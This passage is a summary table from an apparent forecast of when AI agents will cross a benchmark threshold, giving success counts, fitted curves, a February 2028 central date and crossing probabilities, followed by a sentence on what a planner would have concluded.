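| Successes | 6 and 10 out of 240 |
| Curves tried | Logistic, exponential and Gompertz, giving 10% to 13% for November 2026 |
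| Central date | February 2028 on the logistic curve |
| Hindcast error | None for this benchmark. On METR's tasks, an earlier trend underestimated later models by a median factor of 3.6 |
| Chance of crossing | 12% by the end of 2026, 47% by the end of 2027, 72% by the end of 2030 |
| Chance of no crossing | 28% by the end of 2030 and 16% ever, both higher if the ceiling might be below 50% |
| Not covered | A change in the trend, and changes to the agents' software or budget |

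Anyone planning around February 2028 would have seen from this that the chance of crossing by then was close to 50%, and that the only available hindcast pointed to an earlier date.
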